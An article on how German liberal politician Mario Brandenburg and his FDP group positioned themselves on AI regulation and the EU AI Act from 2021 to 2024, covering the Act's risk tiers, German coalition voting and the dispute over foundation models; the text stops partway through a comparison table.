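# Mario Brandenburg on AI regulation and the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

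## Mario Brandenburg's offices and the law at issue

Mario Brandenburg, born in 1983, is a German computer scientist and politician of the Free Democratic Party (FDP), a small liberal party that favours free markets. He sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, from 2017 to 2025. From June 2022 to November 2024 he was Parliamentary State Secretary in the Federal Ministry of Education and Research, assisting the minister and speaking for the ministry in parliament. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, while Brandenburg was in opposition, and it came into force while he was in government.

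According to the research ministry's biography, BMBF's *Mario Brandenburg*, Brandenburg has a master's degree in business informatics and started at SAP, Europe's largest software company, as a working student in 2009. He stayed until 2017, toward the end as a cloud integration architect and consultant. He had joined the FDP in 2010 and won a seat on the local council of Rülzheim, in Rhineland-Palatinate, in 2014. The day after he took his seat in the Bundestag, a party news item about its new young members, *Mario Brandenburg ist ein Experte im Politikfeld Digitalisierung* (2017), presented him as an expert on digital policy.

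The FDP was in opposition during Brandenburg's first term. He was technology spokesman for its parliamentary group and sat on the committees for research and for digital affairs. After the 2021 election, he helped negotiate for the FDP on digital innovation and infrastructure with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens. The three parties formed the "traffic-light coalition", which governed from December 2021. He was the FDP group's spokesman for research, technology and innovation for the first six months, then moved to the ministry under Bettina Stark-Watzinger, also of the FDP. In April 2024 he announced that he would not stand for parliament again. He lost his ministry post when the coalition broke up that November.

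Jens Brandenburg, another FDP politician, was a Parliamentary State Secretary in the same ministry. Bundestag papers distinguish the two by region, with "Südpfalz" for Mario and "Rhein-Neckar" for Jens.

Mario Brandenburg had worked on AI policy before there was a European bill. From 2018 to 2020 the Bundestag ran an inquiry commission on AI, in which members of parliament and outside experts studied the subject together without legislating on it. *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (Röspel 2020), an announcement by an SPD member of the commission, reports that it had 38 members and delivered a report of some 800 pages in October 2020. Brandenburg represented the FDP on the commission but had a modest role in its detailed work. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists him as a deputy member of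 two of the six project groups, those on the economy and the media, in both cases behind the outside expert Aljoscha Burchardt. He chaired neither group. He was more visible at the end, when a photograph from the Bundestag (2020) shows him on the panel where the party groups gave their closing assessments that September. An undated profile, femtech.health's *Mario Brandenburg*, calls him spokesman on the commission, but the ministry's biography does not include that title. According to a footnote in the summary by the project group on work, which the Bundestag published, members disagreed about whether to sort AI systems into levels of "criticality". That idea later became central to the AI Act. Brandenburg was not in that group, and the footnote does not record who took which side.

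### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bases duties on the risk posed by each use of AI, so most uses carry few duties or none. The Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), a research paper for members of parliament, sets out four levels of risk.

Article 5 bans eight kinds of AI practice. The best known is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them worse for it in unrelated matters.

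The Act's next category after banned systems is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, and most of the Act's requirements concern them. A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. Or it may serve a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, which covers eight fields, including education, employment, policing, border control and the courts. A provider may itself classify a system in one of these fields as not high-risk if the system does not profile people and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or tidying up work that a person has already finished. The provider must still register the system and show the authorities its reasoning on request, and it faces penalties if it misclassifies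 the system to avoid the high-risk requirements.

A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, check the training data for flaws that could lead to discrimination, write technical documentation, keep logs, and make sure that a human can oversee the system in use. A conformity assessment then checks that the system meets these requirements. Depending on the system, the provider does this assessment itself or brings in an outside body. Only then may it affix the CE mark and put the product on the market. Lawyers call this ex-ante regulation because the requirements apply before sale or use, whereas liability law determines who pays after harm has occurred. Much of the German debate about the Act concerned how widely ex-ante regulation should apply, and Brandenburg led a motion on that question in April 2021.

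The third level covers transparency duties. A company that runs a chatbot must let people know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, stays almost free of rules under the Act, though firms that provide or professionally use any AI system must make sure their staff understand it well enough. Other law, including data protection and product safety law, still applies at every level.

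The Act treats two kinds of AI outside the four levels. General-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks, including ones their developers did not foresee, have a separate chapter that negotiators added after the Commission's proposal. AI developed and used solely for scientific research is exempt. This exemption is relevant to Brandenburg's later post because it excluded much of what a research ministry oversees from the Act.

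The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021, five months before the German election. The Council, made up of the member states' ministers, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament did so in June 2023. Negotiators for the two institutions and the Commission reached a deal in December 2023, in closed talks known as the trilogue. The member states' ambassadors approved the result unanimously on 2 February 2024, according to an economics ministry release reprinted in Silicon Saxony's *BMWK* (2024). The regulation is dated 13 June 2024, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.

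The Act imposed no immediate obligations on companies when it entered into force. The bans and the duty to train staff applied from 2 February 2025, and the text as adopted set August 2026 for most of the rest. Brandenburg was in office while the Act was being made and Germany began preparing for it, but he left the ministry before the first of these rules applied.

### How Germany decides its vote

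A German minister votes in the Council on behalf of the whole government, so the ministries have to agree on a position first. For each EU bill, one or two ministries take the lead, draft the position and clear it with the others. Disputes that officials cannot settle go to more senior levels. EBD's *Europapolitische Koordinierung der Bundesregierung 2025* (2025) charts the present government's arrangements, under which disputes can go to a round of state secretaries for EU affairs and, as a last resort, to the chancellor and the cabinet. The chancellor in the traffic-light coalition also had the constitutional power to set policy guidelines, but it was uncertain whether he would use it against a coalition partner.

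On the AI Act the economics ministry and the justice ministry led jointly, under a decree that Chancellor Olaf Scholz issued on 8 December 2021. The ministry for digital affairs and transport presented the agreed position in the Council. All of this appears in the Bundestag's *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024), a set of government answers to the opposition, in which the government added that the same two ministries would keep the lead when Germany put the Act into practice. By party, the division looked like this:

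| Ministry | Party of the minister | Part in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and climate | Greens (Robert Habeck) | Joint lead |
| Justice | FDP (Marco Buschmann) | Joint lead |
| Digital affairs and transport | FDP (Volker Wissing) | Presented Germany's position in the Council |
| Education and research | FDP (Bettina Stark-Watzinger) | No lead |

The FDP was thus well placed to shape the German position, since it held two of the three ministries that mattered most. Brandenburg had less opportunity to do so because he served in a fourth, the research ministry, as an assistant to the minister. That ministry could comment on drafts, like any other with a stake in them, but could not write them. The Bundestag's digital committee held a public session on 15 November 2023, in the middle of the trilogue. The minutes, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), list government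 guests from the three ministries with a formal part in the Act and none from research. The two politicians who answered for the government, Anna Christmann of the Greens and Daniela Kluckert of the FDP, had both chaired project groups in the old inquiry commission. The attendance fits the formal division of labour, though one session proves little about who talked to whom inside the government.

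If the partners cannot agree, Germany normally abstains in Brussels. Coalition agreements usually require this, as the political scientist Wimmel explains in *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union*. Any one of the three parties could therefore keep Germany from voting yes by refusing to give way. Officials in Brussels mockingly call this the "German vote", which Süß (2026), in *Merz’ European Policy-making*, defines as Germany's inability to take a position because its ministries have not agreed.

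Most EU laws need a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Only votes in favour count towards either figure, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. States representing more than 35 per cent of the population can therefore block a law by withholding their support. Germany had 18.72 per cent in the spring of 2024, so if it abstained, other states would need just over 16.28 per cent to pass that threshold. A blocking minority must also include at least four states, so Germany cannot stop a law with only one or two large allies, but it may come close with one of them and a few smaller states.

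The Supply Chain Directive, which makes large companies answer for abuses at their suppliers, is an example. The FDP refused its consent shortly before a vote planned for February 2024. Germany would have had to abstain, which put the majority in doubt, and the vote was called off. Italy dropped its resistance after changes to the text, and the law passed, although Germany still abstained. The FDP had delayed the law and helped to get it changed, but had not stopped it. Germany also abstained on the Platform Work Directive and the Forced Labour Regulation because the coalition had no common position, according to Table.Media's *German Vote* (2024).

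Wimmel examined the Council's votes from 2010 to 2023 and found that Poland, Hungary and above all the United Kingdom had been outvoted more often than Germany. His criticism is that Germany did poorly for a country with so much voting weight and such consistently pro-European governments. Not every dispute within the German government ended in an abstention. In *Konsequenzen aus dem Abstimmungsverhalten der Bundesregierung auf EU-Ebene* (April 2024), Hennig-Wellsow, Bünger and colleagues from the Left party counted the AI Act among the files on which the government had seldom appeared united. That was an opposition judgement, and Germany had voted yes on the Act two months earlier. But an abstention is possible from the start of such negotiations, and this gave the FDP, the smallest of the three coalition partners, influence out of proportion to its size.

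### Four kinds of evidence

There are few known statements on AI regulation in Brandenburg's own words. Most of what connects him to the subject is text that he signed, his parliamentary group issued, or his government agreed on. These texts differ considerably as evidence of his view.

Brandenburg's own words are the best evidence of his views. As an opposition spokesman he could say more or less what he thought, within his party's line, but as a state secretary he answered for a ministry, and state secretaries do not usually criticise government policy in public. A remark from 2021 is therefore a better guide to his personal opinion than a similar one from 2023. Some descriptions of him also call for caution because they may be his own. The Rise of AI conference's speaker profile, *Mario Brandenburg, Parl. State Secretary (ret)*, calls him an "outspoken optimist" about technology, and femtech.health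 uses the same sentence, so it probably came from his office. The phrase describes his temperament, and an optimist about AI can still want strict rules for software that picks job applicants.

The position of Mario Brandenburg's name on a motion helps show how involved he was. FDP motions in the Bundestag carried long lists of names, and most signatories had no particular connection with the subject. A motion of September 2020 by Sitta, Brandenburg and colleagues (2020) lists Frank Sitta, Mario Brandenburg and Manuel Höferlin first, then the other names alphabetically. Presumably the first three led the work on the motion and the others, who include Jens Brandenburg, added their support. A name at the top of such a list is good evidence that the person stood behind the text and probably helped prepare it, but not that he chose every sentence. Mario Brandenburg's name is also among those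 at the top of the April 2021 motion.

FDP group papers are weaker evidence of Brandenburg's views, especially after June 2022. Until then he was responsible for technology in the group, which probably did not take positions on AI against his advice. After he joined the ministry, others spoke for the group, including Maximilian Mordhorst at the committee session of November 2023.

Government policy is the most plentiful material on Brandenburg but the least direct evidence of his own views, because it records what three parties could agree on. In its answers of September 2024, for example, the government promised a supervisory structure for the AI Act that would be friendly to business and innovation. An FDP paper could have used the same words, but the answers came in a letter from the economics ministry, which a Green ran. Such a text can show a position that Brandenburg, as a member of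 the government's wider team, was prepared to serve under. Only the other three kinds of evidence help show whether he would have written it that way himself.

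## 2021: the motion against regulating AI in advance

On 13 April 2021, eight days before the Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act, the FDP group submitted a motion on AI to the Bundestag. Such a motion asks parliament to call on the government to act, and does not change the law even if passed. *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (Brandenburg, Suding and colleagues, 2021) contains 18 demands addressed to Angela Merkel's government of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and SPD. *Mündigkeit* is the ability to judge and decide for oneself, and much of the text is about teaching people enough about AI to do so.

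Mario Brandenburg is the first of the motion's 49 named signatories. He and the next five are listed ahead of the others, who appear in alphabetical order. His place on the list suggests that he helped write the motion. Marco Buschmann and Bettina Stark-Watzinger, who both later became ministers, appear further down. The motion was also the official position of the FDP group, whose chairman, Christian Lindner, signed for all its members.

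Most of the 18 items concern data literacy in schools, venture capital, access to data and mobile networks, and have little to do with regulation. The main passage on regulation is item 17, a dense paragraph near the end.

### Risky technology and risky uses

Under item 17, the government should not slow the development and use of AI unnecessarily. Certification should start from existing standards for systems without AI, with new standards added only where needed. The government should refrain from ex-ante regulation. Any regulation it does introduce should respond to an actual need and take account of differences between sectors.

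The signatories based this on a distinction between risky technologies and risky areas of use. They wrote that AI is not a risky technology, but that in some areas it is important to analyse whether regulation is needed and, if necessary, to close gaps in liability, where someone suffers harm and nobody has to pay for it. For example, much the same image recognition technique can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours on a scan, but only the second use puts anyone's health at risk.

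In the last sentence of item 17, the signatories called on the government to specify which requirements apply to how systems work in risky areas. This is hard to reconcile with their rejection of ex-ante regulation, because such requirements normally amount to it. On a strict reading, they wanted no new requirements before sale anywhere and would have left the rest to liability law. More plausibly, they opposed advance rules for AI in general but accepted them for particular sectors once someone had shown the need. This reading gives the last sentence a purpose and fits their acceptance of existing certification, under which a medical device containing AI would still have needed the same approval as any other medical device. But they did not name any risky areas, so it is hard to tell how much regulation they would have accepted in practice.

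Other parts of the motion call for rules outright. In item 5, the signatories asked the government to propose transparency rules, including a digital "package leaflet" like the one that comes with medicine. It would tell people which categories of data an AI application processes and produces, while the exact workings of the system would remain a trade secret. The signatories believed that the leaflet and the information people can already request under EU data protection law would together be enough for people to understand and assess a result. That seems optimistic, because a bank customer who learns that a program uses income and address to calculate a credit score still does not know why the score is low.

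Item 4 includes the principle that a human must have the final decision, but the signatories did not make it a legal duty. The principle comes at the end of a passage on public information campaigns, in which they cite the Finnish online course "Elements of AI" as a model. In item 11, they ask for regulatory sandboxes, for instance in a particular hospital or on a motorway, where researchers could try out their results under lighter rules but still under control. In item 7, they complain that missing rules also hinder business, because applications without approval or a legal framework cannot become products and founders therefore take their ideas abroad.

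### The debate of 16 April

The Bundestag debated the motion three days later, in a 30-minute slot shared with four other papers. According to the minutes (*Stenografischer Bericht, 222. Sitzung*, 2021), Brandenburg spoke for the FDP but used his time on microchips, the subject of one of the other papers. He compared the government's 400 million euros over four years with the 28 billion that South Korea's industry leaders had announced for the next year. He argued that a country that became dependent on others for chips could stop writing AI strategies, because there is no software without hardware. He wanted the government to attract foreign manufacturers instead of trying to build everything itself, saying the state lacked the money and competence to keep up.

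Brandenburg mentioned neither his motion nor the regulation of AI. He did express, in his own words, a preference for markets over state direction, which fits item 17. But this is weak evidence of his views on regulation, because a person can oppose state chip factories and still want safety checks on medical software.

Other speakers said more about rules. A draft of the Commission's proposal had become public that week, and Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD called it fairly toothless and in large part dangerous. She objected that manufacturers of many high-risk systems, such as software that assesses creditworthiness or supports judges, could simply vouch for their own products. She wanted a risk-based approach like the one already proposed by the government's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body. The FDP signatories also started from the risk of particular uses, but they wanted fewer new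 checks before sale, while she wanted stricter ones.

Petra Sitte of the Left called the lack of concrete regulatory proposals in the government's AI strategy a capital mistake. Anna Christmann of the Greens spoke about research funding and did not discuss regulation. Only René Röspel, also of the SPD, addressed the FDP motion directly. He found some of it legitimate and worth examining, but its demand for better-equipped schools annoyed him because the FDP helped govern his home state, North Rhine-Westphalia, and he thought little of its record on schools there.

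### The day of the proposal

On 21 April, the day the Commission published its proposal, the ALDE Party, the European liberal party to which the FDP belongs, released short statements by four politicians in *Artificial intelligence* (2021). Brandenburg opened his with "Smart regulation is about empowerment", explaining in the same sentence that everyone should be able to live in their own way, with or without AI.

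The remark is Brandenburg's own and matches the motion's theme of people deciding for themselves, but it does not show which rules he wanted. Taken literally, a right to live without AI would need quite strict rules, since an employer might have to offer applicants a way to avoid its software. One sentence in a party campaign is not enough to show that he wanted such rules. ALDE also gathered the statements before the Commission released its proposal, so he was not responding to that text, and there is no known reaction from him to it.

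The Commission had accepted much of the distinction in item 17. Its proposal took a risk-based approach, as the think tank cep's *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* notes. Like the FDP signatories, the Commission considered what a system was for. But the proposal also used a list of techniques to determine which software counted as AI. The legal scholars Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann accordingly described the draft as an attempt to regulate a new technology as it develops, and compared it with the EU's data protection law. A supporter of item 17 could have objected to the list, although it was so broad that it left out little modern software.

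### An example: software that ranks job applicants

A program that ranks job applicants shows how the motion and the proposal differ in practice. This comparison is an interpretation of the two texts, not one made by Brandenburg, the FDP or the Commission.

A motion by the far-right AfD about hiring software was on the agenda of 16 April. *Keine gesetzliche Regulierung des Einsatzes von KI-Lösungen in der Personalrekrutierung* (Cotar, Espendiller and colleagues, 2021) describes a software firm that trains a hiring program on data about a client's successful employees, most of whom are around 30. Applicants over 45 would then most likely be screened out, whatever their qualifications. Since the program handles every application, it would treat a whole group unfairly and not just one person.

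The European Commission's proposal, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates zur Festlegung* (2021), listed hiring as a high-risk field. The firm would have had to examine its training data, document the system and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This would have given it a fair chance of noticing the problem with age before the program rejected anyone. But the firm would have carried out the assessment itself, so the protection would have depended on its honesty and skill, which was what worried Korkmaz-Emre.

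Under the motion, the firm could have begun selling at once, because ordinary personnel software generally needed no certificate. An applicant could have read in the leaflet that the program ranks applicants from their CVs, but not that it marks older people down. A human would have made the final decision, but a recruiter who looks only at the top 20 of 500 applications never sees the others. A rejected applicant could have sued the employer under Germany's equal treatment law, but a single rejection letter gives little reason to suspect discrimination. Because the pattern shows up only in the data on all the applicants, which the employer or the software firm holds, liability after the fact would have been a weak safeguard.

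There were still reasons to wait. Cotar and colleagues put the share of German companies using digital tools to find and hire staff at just under 4 per cent, so lawmakers had little experience to draw on. They also pointed out that human recruiters have prejudices too, many of them unconscious, and that software might make hiring fairer. They concluded that the equal treatment law was enough and that lawmakers should not regulate hiring software for the time being. The SPD wanted to involve employees' representatives instead. Röspel told the Bundestag that a planned law would give works councils a say when companies introduced AI, and named staff selection as one of the areas AI would change.

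Brandenburg and his co-signatories did not go as far as the AfD. Item 17 would have let the government set requirements for hiring if an analysis had shown it to be a risky area, and these might have looked much like the Commission's. The signatories also knew that data can be biased, since they asked in item 16 for checks on the data that public authorities release, but they did not ask the same of private software firms. The motion differed from the Commission's proposal mainly in who had to act first. The Commission wanted a firm to show that its product met the requirements before selling it, whereas under item 17 the government first had to show that requirements were needed. By January 2023 the AI Act was well advanced, and the FDP group's *Positionspapier KI-Verordnung* (2023) dealt with which systems should count as high-risk.

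### Rejection

The Bundestag's research committee took up the motion on 5 May, two weeks after the Commission's proposal. Every group except the FDP voted against the motion, and the committees for economics and digital affairs split the same way that day. The research committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), records the groups' reasons.

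The Greens criticised the motion for leaving out the European initiative and disliked the idea of separate regulatory proposals. They said they were surprised that the FDP wanted extra regulation. The motion rejects ex-ante regulation, but the complaint makes sense as a reply to item 5, in which the signatories asked the German government for transparency rules. Such national rules could have duplicated the proposed EU law or clashed with it. The signatories had not mentioned the coming proposal, though the Commission had been preparing for it since its White Paper of February 2020. In item 8, which is mostly about competition law, they did call a uniform European legal framework indispensable in the long run.

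The SPD replied that the government was already meeting several of the demands, citing a project for training teachers, funding for AI in smaller companies and programmes for AI at universities. The report records no answer from the SPD or the Greens to the central claim of item 17, that rules should wait until someone has shown a need for them in a particular sector.

The government thought it unwise to regulate AI only at the national level. It wanted European rules tied to applications that did not hinder innovation, which is close to the second half of item 17. It was also already discussing a clause to protect research, both in the EU law and in its German implementation. Anja Karliczek of the CDU then led the research ministry, so the wish for special treatment of research predated the FDP's time there.

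Brandenburg was one of the committee's six rapporteurs, the members who prepare and sign its report. The report attributes the FDP's remarks to the group, not to him by name. The summary once uses "he", which could fit Brandenburg but also several of his colleagues. The speaker mocked the government's AI strategy for starting 23 sentences with "We want", praised its longer list of projects and the extra two billion euros, and criticised how slowly the money was flowing. Although this committee examined the motion most closely, the summary records nothing from the FDP on ex-ante regulation, and so no defence of item 17, which the group itself had proposed.

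The full Bundestag rejected the motion on 25 June, the last day of its last regular sitting week before the election. *Stenografischer Bericht, 237. Sitzung* (2021) shows that only the FDP supported it. Thomas Sattelberger spoke for the FDP group in the joint debate on research before the vote, and Brandenburg did not speak. Opposition motions usually fail, and two others that Brandenburg had led, on the bioeconomy, failed the same way a moment later. But minutes earlier the other opposition parties, the Greens, the Left and the AfD, had all voted for an FDP motion on patent law, which the governing parties defeated. They therefore did not vote against the AI motion merely because it came from the FDP, although only the Greens' reason is on record.

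## 2022 and 2023: the coalition's position and the rules for general-purpose models

In late 2021, five months after the Bundestag rejected the FDP's motion, the FDP, the SPD and the Greens backed the AI Act and a risk-based approach with several levels in their coalition agreement. They promised to define liability rules and to avoid ex-ante regulation that hinders innovation. They also wanted European law to rule out automated scoring of citizens by the state and biometric recognition in public places, the identification of people by their faces or other bodily features.

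The promise on ex-ante regulation is weaker than item 17 of the 2021 motion, because Brandenburg and his co-signatories had objected to more than just rules that hinder innovation. Under the promise, a Green minister could accept most of the Commission's proposal, while an FDP minister could still ask for cuts. Brandenburg sat in the working group on digital innovation and infrastructure, so he may well have contributed to the passage, but it remains unclear who proposed which sentence.

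In May 2022 the government set out its position on hiring software in a reply to questions from the AfD, *Geplante EU-Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für die Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz*. It agreed with the Commission that such software was high-risk because it endangered applicants' fundamental rights. Faulty training data could lead to discrimination, so the government considered a prior conformity assessment necessary. The FDP had resisted this kind of ex-ante regulation a year earlier. The Green-led economics ministry sent the reply on behalf of the whole government. Brandenburg, then still the FDP group's technology spokesman, is not known to have objected, though coalition spokesmen rarely attack the government's answers to the opposition.

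### The FDP group's paper of January 2023

In January 2023 the FDP parliamentary group published six recommendations for the negotiations on the AI Act, in which it welcomed a uniform European framework (FDP-Fraktion 2023). It saw ChatGPT, released two months earlier, as a sign of how fast the technology was moving. It worried mainly that German firms were adopting AI too slowly, and cited a survey by the industry association Bitkom in which only 5 per cent of companies with fewer than 100 employees used AI.

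Brandenburg's name does not appear in the paper. The imprint lists Johannes Vogel as legally responsible for it. Brandenburg had moved to the research ministry the previous summer. He still belonged to the group as a member of parliament, but there is no evidence that he worked on the text.

The group first wanted a narrower definition of AI, so that the Act would not accidentally cover ordinary software. The definition would have included machine learning, where a program derives its rules from data, and knowledge-based systems, where people write the rules, but only if they carried risks specific to AI. The conservative opposition wanted to narrow it further. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a July motion, asked for a definition centred on machine learning, because the conservatives feared that including knowledge-based systems would bring in conventional programs.

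The FDP group accepted the high-risk category but wanted to keep it small. It wanted the Commission to be able to remove a use from the category if that use turned out not to endanger fundamental rights. The group called this a "learning regulation". Its only concrete demand was for a way to remove uses, but the Commission's proposal already contained a power to add new ones.

The group wanted most companies to carry out the conformity assessment themselves, following clear lists of requirements. It opposed new outside testing bodies because of the cost and delay. It also noted that the rules were written mainly for lawyers, whom most start-ups do not employ, and asked the Commission for practical guides well before the rules applied. In regulatory sandboxes, the group wanted firms to be able to depart from parts of data protection law and even parts of the AI Act. It wanted the results documented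 so that lawmakers could use them when revising the rules.

The sixth recommendation concerned general-purpose AI. Since developers cannot foresee every use, the group supported dividing the duties. The original developer would have to meet realistic requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and pass the relevant information to firms that build products on the system. The group also recommended that developers of open-source AI, who publish their work for others to use and change, be liable only for their own part and not take on the duties of a company that later sells a product containing it.

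Much of this continues the 2021 motion, including the focus on uses, the sandboxes and the concern for small firms. The main change is in the burden of proof. Item 17 would have required the government to show that a sector needed rules before imposing any, whereas the scheme the FDP group accepted in 2023 treats hiring software as high-risk unless someone shows that it is harmless. Once the group had stopped opposing prior checks in principle, self-assessment was a way to make them cheaper. Its members may not have changed their minds. In April 2021 they could still argue about whether to have such a law, but by January 2023 the member states had already agreed on a text, and the FDP was in government.

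### Facial recognition

The group also asked the government to press "even more clearly" for bans on social scoring and on biometric face recognition in public, as the coalition partners had agreed. This was a mild rebuke to a government in which the FDP held the justice and digital ministries. Germany wanted to ban live identification, in which a system checks passers-by as a camera films them, but it did not want European law to exclude retrospective identification, in which the police search recorded footage.

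Members of the Left asked whether this broke the coalition agreement. In its reply of August 2023, the federal government said it did not, arguing that the partners had rejected biometric recording for surveillance and that examining evidence after a crime was different (Bundesregierung, 2023). That is a narrow reading, since the agreement also called for ruling out biometric recognition in public, without mentioning a purpose.

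The argument continued in the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 November. According to the minutes, Malte Büttner of the FDP-led justice ministry said that identification no longer counted as live once the recording had ended and investigators were looking for a particular person. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left replied that the police could then film every demonstration and run the footage against a database of offenders the next day. Everyone present, she said, would have to expect that they might be identified, including people who had done nothing. Armand Zorn of the SPD asked whether a judge would have to approve such a search, and asked again when he got no direct answer. On this point, an FDP-led ministry was defending a weaker ban than the FDP group had asked for in January.

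### The coalition partners in October 2023

The Bundestag debated the AI Act for almost 70 minutes on 13 October 2023, on the basis of motions by the CDU/CSU and the AfD. The Bundestag's summary of the debate, *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), does not mention Brandenburg. Speakers from all three governing parties defended the risk-based approach but gave different reasons.

Parsa Marvi of the SPD acknowledged the benefits of generative AI, then spoke about disinformation, discrimination and the spread of sensitive personal data. Tabea Rößner of the Greens said that common standards gave companies legal certainty and equal conditions, and she called demands for deregulation "anachronistic". Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP mostly attacked the CDU/CSU, whose AI strategies while in government had not mentioned generative AI.

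The two state secretaries who spoke for the government were closer still, and each made a point that might be expected from the other's party. Michael Theurer of the FDP wanted a framework for trustworthy AI in which the law could also punish abuses. Franziska Brantner of the Greens wanted the risk-based approach so that AI could achieve a great deal.

In the committee a month later, all three parties rejected the CDU/CSU motion. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP agreed with much of it but said it neglected civil rights. Rößner objected that it did not mention biometric mass surveillance or sustainability, and Zorn thought it did not go far enough. The CDU/CSU had blamed disputes among the ministries for Germany's weak influence in Brussels. That was an opposition party's account, but Germany had indeed approved the Council's position in December 2022 only with a written statement asking for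 further improvements.

The FDP differed from its partners in emphasis. In *WISSING-Interview*, from April 2023, the FDP's digital minister Volker Wissing said that AI must not manipulate people, but that regulation must not go too far. In November the FDP-Fraktion (2023) published a second paper, on the opportunities of AI, which proposed among other things that AI should process families' applications for benefits. At first an official would approve each decision, but that step would end once the system made almost no errors. Families could still object and have a person review the result. In the 2021 motion, by contrast, Brandenburg and his co-signatories had wanted a human to make the final decision. Removing the official's approval would save a great deal of work, but applicants would have to find the remaining mistakes themselves.

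### The dispute over foundation models

The risk-based approach is hard to apply to a foundation model, because the same model may write advertising copy for one customer and assess job applicants for another. In December 2022 the Council put off dealing with most of this problem by asking the Commission to study the effects of possible rules first. In June 2023 the European Parliament instead proposed an Article 28b, with binding duties for every developer of a foundation model. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and those offering generative AI would also have had to disclose which content was machine-made and list the copyrighted works used for training.

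German industry had objected to such plans before the Parliament voted. Hahn (2023), in *Rise of AI*, reported from a Berlin conference in May. Jörg Bienert, president of the German AI Association, compared the developer of a general-purpose system there to a maker of screws. He argued that it made no sense to demand the same quality of every screw, whether it was meant for an IKEA shelf or an aircraft wing. Jonas Andrulis, head of the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, which developed its own language models, warned that further obstacles could leave Europe dependent on others.

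Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, made the opposite comparison in the Science Media Center's *AI Act* (2023), a press briefing during the final negotiations. If lead is getting into a mountain spring, she said, it is better to clean up the spring than to make every household install a filter. She also used the industry's main argument against it, saying that if a technology has so many uses that nobody can foresee the risks, that is a reason to treat it as high-risk.

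Each comparison fits some of the risks. If a model has learned from its training data to associate certain names with poor qualifications, every product built on it may have the same fault. The developer is best placed to find that fault, so rules for applications alone would miss much of the problem. But the developer cannot know that a customer will reject everyone who scores below an arbitrary cutoff, and rules for models alone would not cover that decision.

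The German government mainly favoured regulating applications. In August it opposed classing all generative AI as high-risk. By 25 October, in its *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, it was arguing that duties for general-purpose AI had to be foreseeable, proportionate and achievable, and that risks arise only when someone uses a system. It welcomed transparency about training data in principle, as long as this was feasible for developers and let them keep legitimate secrets.

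In November, Germany, France and Italy jointly proposed compulsory self-regulation of foundation models through codes of conduct. Developers would publish "model cards" explaining a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, though these could follow if developers broke the code. The AI Act's ordinary rules would still cover applications of the models.

The Green-led economics ministry also publicly supported the joint paper's central idea, so the paper was not simply a success for the FDP over its partners. The ministry shared the lead on the AI Act and had sent the October answers. On 15 November, just before the paper became public, the ministry's representative Anna Christmann, a Green, told the digital committee that the government wanted to separate the development of models from their use. She said that development should be subject to transparency rules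 and some general information, and that the main part of the Act should deal with use. When a member asked whether Germany was protecting companies such as Aleph Alpha, Christmann answered that it wanted the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe. Her remarks do not establish who drafted the joint paper.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina who took part in the same briefing as Wachter, thought self-regulation would fail because a company could withdraw from it, as Elon Musk had done at Twitter. The three governments called their version compulsory, but without sanctions that would have meant little at the beginning. Hacker also cited a study by the Future Society, a policy organisation, which put the cost of developing a leading model at roughly 60 million euros and the cost of complying with rules like the Parliament's at about 1 per cent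 of that, or some 600,000 euros per model. He believed Aleph Alpha and its French competitor Mistral could afford this.

### The December compromise

The negotiators settled on two levels of binding duties. All providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

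The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations in total. Spain, which led the negotiations for the Council, had suggested 10²⁶, ten times as many. Hacker wanted 10²⁴ because he expected the Spanish threshold to exclude even GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. Computing effort is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model can also do harm. The Commission can therefore classify other models as posing systemic risk too.

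Germany, France and Italy thus failed to prevent binding rules. Providers can still use codes of practice to show that they comply, but the duties apply even to companies that do not sign one, and the Commission can impose fines. For ordinary models, the duties mostly concern transparency, which is close to what Christmann had described. The chapter has applied since the summer of 2025, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*.

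### An example: a start-up using another firm's model

The table compares the obligations that two firms would have under the three texts. One is a start-up that sells a program for ranking job applicants, and the other is the larger company whose language model the program is built on. The comparison is an interpretation of the texts and assumes that the program counts as high-risk.

| Text | The company that developed the model | The start-up |
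|---|---|---|
| FDP group's paper, January 2023 | Meets realistic requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and informs the start-up | Meets the high-risk requirements, normally checking its own compliance |
| Three-country paper, November 2023 | Publishes a model card under a code of conduct, with no sanctions at first | Meets the AI Act's requirements for the application |
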